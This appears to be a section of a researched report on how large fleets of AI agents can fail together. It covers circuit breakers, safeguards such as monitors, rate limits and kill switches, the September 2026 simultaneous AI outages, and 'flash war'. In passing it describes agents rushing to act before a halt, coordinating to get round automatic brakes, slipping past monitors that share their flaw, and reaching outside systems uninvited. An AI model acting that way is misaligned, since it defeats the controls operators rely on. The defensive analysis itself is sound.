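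The market-wide brake did not trip, because the index it used was partly out of date. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the summary of an SEC staff study, explains that many shares had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, so the index still contained their prices from the previous Friday. The index showed a fall of 5.2%, while the largest fund tracking it had fallen 7.8%. A brake needs a measurement that stays accurate during the failure, but this one became inaccurate when trading was most disorderly. The error may have been lucky, since the broad market began to recover within minutes without a halt.

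China's experience was worse. On 1 January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large shares moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The circuit breaker tripped on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January. Kohlmann (2016) reports in *China's regulators change rules* that on 7 January the index reached the 7% limit one minute after trading resumed from the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. It said the mechanism had amplified volatility, according to *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a review from BOFIT at the Bank of Finland.

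The likely reason is that investors who expect a halt hurry to sell before it. Subrahmanyam (1994) had already described this danger in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. The thresholds were also close together and low for such a volatile market. Kohlmann and BOFIT both report an estimate that the brake would have tripped 20 times within a few months of 2015, though they disagree about which months.

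Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of this rush to sell, often called the magnet effect. In the model, investors cannot trade during a halt and must bear the risk of any bad news, so shares are worth less as a halt approaches. The price falls further, which brings the halt closer. In E-mini futures trading from 2013 to 2020, volatility and selling rose as the market approached a threshold, which fits the model. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a market that has already fallen a long way is usually volatile with or without a circuit breaker.

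*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study on the website of the stock exchanges' trade association, found the opposite for the four US halts of March 2020. Traders held back just before each halt, and afterwards prices were steadier and trading was cheaper. Chen told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction in those weeks and would probably have managed without the halts. The exchanges have an interest in a favourable result, but the two studies may both be right about their own main finding. A circuit breaker can calm a market if its threshold is high, but it can make traders rush to sell if the market can reach that threshold on an ordinary bad day.

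South Korea has kept its circuit breaker despite heavy use. It has three stages, triggered by falls of 8%, 15% and 20%, and the first two stop trading for 20 minutes and then hold a ten-minute auction, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). A separate, milder rule restricts only program trading. On 28 July 2026 the milder rule took effect first, but the main index still went on to fall 8%. On 6 November the circuit breaker stopped trading at 9:03 a.m., its tenth use of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Ten halts in a year suggest that the threshold is too low or that the year was very turbulent, but the count alone is not enough to tell which.

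Operators of a fleet of AI agents should plan the restart as carefully as the stop. If a million paused copies all resume at once, they may trigger another halt, as the funds did in 2015, so the operator should restart them in small groups. A magnet effect is less likely, because most copies would not know the threshold. But an agent that did know it might hurry to finish its task before the halt.

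### Other ways to limit the damage

The next table applies six safeguards to the fleet in the worked example. It assumes that each safeguard works as designed and that people still stop the failure after 75 minutes, unless a row gives another time.

| Safeguard | Harmful actions | Which failures it limits | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500,000 | | | |
| Staged release to 1% of copies | 45,000 | Flaws that a change introduces | A measurement that would reveal the flaw | Delay |
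| Automatic brake after 5 seconds | 5,000 | Shared flaws, contagion and overload | A reliable signal and a safe way to pause | False stops |
| Rate limit of one irreversible action per copy every 5 minutes | 150,000 | Shared flaws, contagion and overload, by slowing them | A list of irreversible actions | Slower legitimate work |
| Separate monitor that blocks 90% of harmful actions | 450,000 | Shared flaws and contagion | A monitor without the same flaw | Computing, delay and false alerts |
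| A different model in half the copies | 2,250,000 | Shared flaws | Models that make different mistakes | Maintaining two systems |
| Switch that stops every copy after 10 minutes | 600,000 | Shared flaws, contagion and overload | Authority to act and access to every copy | All useful work stops |

Staged release works well here only if the latest change introduced the flaw. If a date triggers an old flaw, as at Azure, the total goes back to 4.5 million. The first stage also has to be large enough. If a flaw appears in one session out of 100,000, the operator needs about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and then has to recognise it. OpenAI's trial of the new GPT-4o had enough users but measured the wrong thing. Staging also delays updates, which matters most for security updates.

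A rate limit works even if nobody has noticed a problem, so it helps against silent failures and before the first alarm. It works best when it covers only actions that people cannot undo. An operator can also make more actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for a week or holding large payments for an hour. But a limit on each copy becomes weaker as the fleet grows. If each agent can make one payment every five minutes, a million agents can make 12 million an hour. The operator therefore also needs a limit on the whole fleet that can stop actions automatically, which the limit on Knight's account could not do.

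A monitor is a second program that reads what the copies do and blocks or reports what looks wrong. If it runs on the same model, it may misread the trigger in the same way, and could then catch 90% of harmful actions in ordinary tests but almost none in the real failure. A plain program that adds up payments doesn't have this weakness, but it can only catch what somebody thought to count. A monitor also should not share a clock with the copies. The Antarctic watchdogs had this flaw.

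Monitors can also create a shared bottleneck. If a million healthy copies each take one irreversible action an hour and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand of those actions, people receive 1,000 false alerts an hour. Ten operators, each checking 20 an hour, would get through only a fifth of them. A real alarm could wait a long time in the queue, so the monitor must either be very accurate or block actions without waiting for a person.

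The last safeguard in the table, a switch that stops every copy, is the least selective. In the example, 990,000 of the copies it stops were doing useful work. Stopping for an hour loses a million hours of one copy's work and prevents 3.6 million harmful actions, so it is worthwhile if a harmful action does more harm than losing about 17 minutes of one copy's work. If the alarm has only a 10% chance of being real, that threshold rises to nearly three hours. Stopping is probably still worthwhile if the harmful actions are mistaken payments or deleted databases, but it isn't if they are slightly wrong summaries. An operator can do this calculation beforehand and write down the answer so that the person on call doesn't have to work it out during the emergency.

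That calculation assumes that a stopped copy does no harm, which was false for the robotaxis and would be false for agents halfway through moving money or treating a patient. A switch also doesn't reach copies on customers' own machines, and it doesn't remove the notes that agents left for one another. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that Breeden, of the Bank of England, suggested two kinds of fallback for when a firm's main system is out of action: entirely separate backup systems for key firms, or arrangements for one bank to provide another's basic services. If a company has such a fallback, its staff can press the switch earlier with less risk.

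### A second vendor on 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within the same few hours. This was a hard test of the advice often given to businesses that depend on a language model, which is to keep a second vendor ready. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, wrote during the outages that such failures are common but that it is unusual for all three services to be down at once.

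The times below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 13:30 | Grok's outage begins |
| 14:43 | A routing error cuts some users off from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex |
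| 15:17 | OpenAI puts a fix in place, but more errors follow later |
| 16:16 | Claude's outage ends |
| 16:55 | OpenAI has resolved its remaining errors |
| About 17:00 | The last of Grok's services recover |

Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm an outage. Anthropic, too, spent more time fixing its fault than finding it. It identified the fault within 15 minutes, according to Monitor, and then needed more than two and a half hours to get the fix in place.

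Nobody has established a common cause. OpenAI blamed the routing error, Anthropic an "infrastructure issue", and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. CircleID adds that the large cloud companies had reported no major incidents at the time. A partial link between Claude and Grok is conceivable, because their troubles began within seven minutes of each other and SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners" affected by its outage. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in June that Anthropic was renting one of SpaceX's data centres. This shows that two rival vendors can depend on the same site, but it is no evidence that they did so in this failure.

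It is quite possible that the three outages coincided by chance. Suppose each vendor is down 1% of the time, in outages of three hours each. That figure is invented but plausible. If the outages fall at random, all three vendors will be down together about once in 114 years. But companies change their systems and carry their heaviest traffic mostly in working hours. If all the outages fall within the same quarter of the week, the three will coincide about once in seven years. The actual outages overlapped during working hours, on a Thursday morning in the United States. Users who left one failing service could also have overloaded the next, although OpenAI's explanation does not mention this.

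A second vendor still helped, but how much depended on which vendor it was. Claude's outage lasted 173 minutes. A company that used Claude and could switch to ChatGPT had no working model for at least 34 minutes, from 14:43 to 15:17, and possibly for up to 93 minutes if OpenAI's later errors also affected it. With Grok as its backup, the company could have been without one for 166 of the 173 minutes. These figures are upper limits for many customers, because the outages were partial and some requests still succeeded.

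A company can improve the odds that its backup will work by asking the backup vendor where its models run, though vendors may not answer fully. It also has to test the switch in advance, since instructions written for one model may work badly on another. The backup vendor also needs spare capacity. If a vendor with half the market fails and all its customers move to one with 30%, the second vendor's load rises to 2.7 times its normal level, which might well cause another outage.

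During those 34 minutes, a company already using two of these vendors would have gained nothing by paying for the third, because all three were having problems. A company that could not wait would have needed a fallback that used no outside language model, such as a small model on its own computers, an ordinary program with fixed rules, or employees who still knew how to do the work.

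## Whether millions of more capable agents would fail together more often

More capable agents make fewer mistakes, but people also trust them with more work and check less of it. Both sides of the debate about joint failures accept this, but one expects larger fleets and less supervision to make such failures more common, while the other expects better models and faster corrections to make them rarer.

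### Why joint failures could become more common

A larger fleet gives attackers a stronger reason to look for a shared flaw. Nagaraj and Lee point out that the payoff from an attack can grow with the number of copies while the cost of preparing it stays the same. If an attack costs $1 million to develop and earns $2 from each copy, it loses $800,000 against 100,000 copies but makes a profit of $1 million against a million copies.

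Reliance on a few providers adds to the risk of failing together. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns of critical functions that all depend on the same few providers of models and cloud computing. A decision by one provider can change the risk for thousands of businesses on the same day, even if nothing is broken. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which looks at AI from an insurer's point of view, gives the examples of a provider retiring a model that many companies rely on or releasing one with new abilities, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

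Agents that work longer without review are another concern. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) calculates expected loss by multiplying the probability that a system fails, the probability that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of that harm. A better model lowers the probability of failure, but removing the reviewer raises the probability that a failure causes harm. If a model makes one mistake in 1,000 actions and a reviewer catches 95% of them, five mistakes get through in every 100,000 actions. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes but has no reviewer lets ten through. Longer tasks are also more likely to go wrong. At one mistake in 10,000 actions, a ten-action task goes wrong about once in 1,000 attempts, and a thousand-action task about once in ten.

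Most of these mistakes would have separate causes. But if some shared a cause, a reviewer might notice the pattern after the first few. Without a reviewer, those mistakes could continue across all the agents.

Agents may also do the testing and repairs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that similar models write, defend and test. If one model misses a weakness when writing the program, similar models will probably miss it when defending and testing the program. Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point about AI safety in general, arguing that layers of protection work well only if they tend to fail at different times. Repairs can also make matters worse. Woods (2025) reports that when one automatic cockpit system compensates for another's fault, it can put the aircraft into an unusual state that is harder for the crew to recover from. After CrowdStrike's faulty update,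 technicians could delete the file by hand, but a company whose technicians were copies of the failed model would first have to find people who knew how to do this.

Agents that react to one another can fail together even if each runs on a different model, as the trading programs did in the flash crash. Nagaraj and Lee prove this for agents that imitate their peers more under stress, much as investors do in a panic.

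Nagaraj and Lee also show that, under certain conditions, two kinds of contagion add together. Suppose a compromised agent takes over 0.6 others on average through shared passwords, and uses ordinary messages to persuade another 0.6 to misbehave. The failure would die out if it had only one of these routes, but the two rates add up to 1.2, so it spreads. An inspector who examined only the passwords would think the fleet was safe. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their numbers are illustrative too, so the proofs establish what could happen but not how likely it is.

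### Flash war

Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, has long warned of a "flash war". Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets by themselves. If two countries' weapons faced each other, each side's response could provoke the next faster than commanders could follow. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) compares this to a stock market flash crash, except that an exchange can halt trading and there is no equivalent way to pause a battle.

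A second danger is that identical weapons can fail together. Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a software flaw in one autonomous weapon is probably in every weapon of that type, whereas thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. Even weapons that err less often than soldiers could therefore attack friendly forces all along a front.

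Rare errors can also add up. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in only 11 engagements. With 60 batteries deployed and 41,000 allied flights, there were millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, so a tiny error rate was enough to cause these shootdowns. Human operators did not prevent the two mistakes, but Scharre thinks they prevented many more because they could halt the system once it was clearly failing.

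Armies may give up that protection to keep pace with an opponent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre describes an arms race in speed, where one side's fast but bad machine decisions can push the other side to speed up too. He thinks the pace of war might take several decades to exceed human control, and he says senior US officers still want people in charge. He also thinks AI has a legitimate use in nuclear warning systems, where better information could give leaders more time to decide.

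A flash war might not need autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three US officers, imagined one in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange even though neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025) describes a scenario in which several governments use AI advisers with similar designs and training data, and all the advisers mistake minor military drills for preparations for war. prue calls the scenario "somewhat absurd", but cites war games in which researchers tested five language models, all now old, and found some form of escalation in every one.

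In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a warning of five American missiles was false, partly because a real first strike would have used far more. Scharre says an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do. A current language model could probably follow Petrov's reasoning. But if copies of one model advised every command post, they might all give the same wrong answer.

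No flash war has happened, and the evidence that one could happen is mostly analogy. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, published around the same time as Scharre's early warnings, judged the risk from commonly feared failures to be low, because armed forces use AI systems as one part of a larger process. The comparison with markets also seems weak for drones and missiles, which take time to travel and eventually run out. It seems stronger for cyberattacks, where one side's program could respond to the other's within seconds.

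### Why joint failures could become rarer

A company can correct a fleet of agents far more quickly than it could retrain a million employees. When GPT-4o became too flattering, one change to the shared instructions soon reduced the problem for everyone. A change like this can also spread a new mistake just as widely, so the advantage depends on careful releases.

Heavy use also exposes rare flaws sooner. Suppose a flaw appears in one session in ten million. If a million copies each handle 20 sessions a day, it appears about twice a day, and engineers have a good chance of finding it while the damage is small. A company with 1,000 sessions a day would see it about once every 27 years. But heavy use helps only if ordinary use triggers the flaw in a few copies at a time. Azure's leap-day error, for example, could not have been exposed by any amount of use in 2011, because only a leap day triggered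 it.

Copies also work in different contexts, so an input that misleads one may never reach another. This protection disappears when all the copies receive the same date, update or false report.

Defenders can also use fast agents, such as automatic monitors. Nagaraj and Lee are sceptical that this will be enough, because a detector loses value as attackers become more capable, so the defender has to keep improving it. Removing an agent's ability to do something catastrophic works against attackers of any skill. An agent with no access to a company's bank account can't empty it unless it finds its own way in, as OpenAI's agents found their way into Hugging Face in July 2026.

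### How quickly organisations hand over the work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that people and organisations change more slowly than the technology, and that this will limit how quickly AI affects society. If so, hospitals and banks will probably hand over important decisions to AI gradually, and see some small joint failures before a large one is possible.

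This is a good reason to doubt that millions of unsupervised agents will soon run everything. It applies less to AI companies, which can use new agents on their own systems immediately. The July 2026 attack began inside an AI company. Organisations that are slow to change can also be slow to repair what breaks.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote in their first tests. Mistakes in open-ended work are also harder to notice, so many copies could repeat one for a long time before anyone sees the pattern.

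They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. For a company that depends on agents, resilience would include being able to keep essential work going while the agents are switched off. That helps whether a bad update, an attack or a particular date causes the failure, and nobody has to predict how strongly the copies' failures are correlated.

### Fewer failures but larger ones

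A lower error rate does not by itself make a fleet safer. In a hypothetical example with 1,000,000 copies, a new model fails a tenth as often as the old one, but its failures are a hundred times as correlated. The last three rows of the table use the beta-binomial model.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability p | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Failure correlation r | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Mean failures | 1,000 | 100 |
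| Standard deviation | 1,000 | 3,160 |
| Occasions with no failures | 1 in 1,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Occasions with over 10,000 failures | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 560 |
| Occasions with over 100,000 failures | Practically none | 1 in 4,200 |

The new fleet would work perfectly almost every time, but occasions with more than 10,000 failures would be about 40 times as common as before.

Which fleet is better depends on whether failures do more harm when they happen at the same time. If each failure is a wrong invoice that somebody corrects later, the new fleet does a tenth of the harm. If the people who deal with failures can handle at most 10,000 at once, the old fleet is safer, even though it fails ten times as often.

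The answer also depends on how far the correlation rises. In a fleet this large, the standard deviation is approximately N√(pr), so a tenfold fall in the failure rate p cancels a tenfold rise in the correlation r. In this example, the standard deviation would have stayed at 1,000 if r had risen only to 0.01.

No study predicts a hundredfold rise in how often agents fail together. Ross and colleagues found that correlation rises with capability, but they compared different models, and copies of one model are already highly correlated when they face the same question. Operators largely control how often one trigger reaches many copies, because they decide what the copies read, when they start and whether they can exchange messages.

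### What older failures can prove

The failures of the telephone switches and rocket computers prove that one flaw can disable many machines, and they show in detail how it happens. They aren't evidence of how often it happens or whether it is becoming more common, because investigators write reports about disasters and not about the many days when identical machines worked.

The older cases are also a poor guide because two copies of a language model, unlike Ariane's two reference units, can fail differently on the same task. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) generally gave models each task at least 30 times and divided their errors into a part that repeated and a part that varied. The varying share grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one family of models, larger versions were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent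 on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. *The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

That is encouraging, but copies become nearly independent only when a very large share of their error varies. For numerical errors that average zero across tasks, the correlation between two copies, r, is one minus that share. If half the error varies, r is 0.5, and a million copies are equivalent to only two independent ones. If nine-tenths varies, they are equivalent to ten. Varied mistakes may still do less harm, since a thousand agents that each damage a different file are easier to deal with than a thousand that all sell the same stock. The leading models in the study are more than a year old.

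Unlike telephone switches, language-model agents can coordinate or look for a way around an automatic brake, and either would make joint failure more likely than the older cases suggest. But an agent may also recognise that an instruction makes no sense and stop to ask, while AT&T's switches could only run their program. Testing one copy at a time cannot show which difference matters more because, as Reid and colleagues warn, agents that are safe individually may not be safe together.

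### Evidence that would favour each side

| What to measure | Result that would suggest growing risk | Result that would suggest shrinking risk |
|---|---|---|
| Replays of rare, dangerous situations with each new model | Newer copies still nearly all do the same harmful thing | Few copies do harm, and different ones each time |
| The same tasks with isolated and with connected agents | Contact multiplies the number that misbehave | Agents in contact correct one another |
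| Errors that a monitor misses | The monitor misses more of the agents' errors as both improve | The monitor catches a growing share |
| Unannounced drills with all agents switched off | Staff need longer to restore essential work each year | Staff restore it within a set time |
| The largest incidents per billion agent actions | They become more frequent or more harmful | They become rarer without becoming more harmful |

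In Anthropic's simulation of an earlier incident, two newer models did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5. This is some evidence for the optimists' view, but it covers one situation and one company's models.

Insurers could help with the last row, because they would pay for many of the losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* separates losses from a single point of failure, losses from a trigger that hits separate users at the same time, and losses from agents' effects on one another. If insurers recorded their claims by category and tracked how many agents they covered, researchers could see which kind of loss was growing faster than the number of agents.
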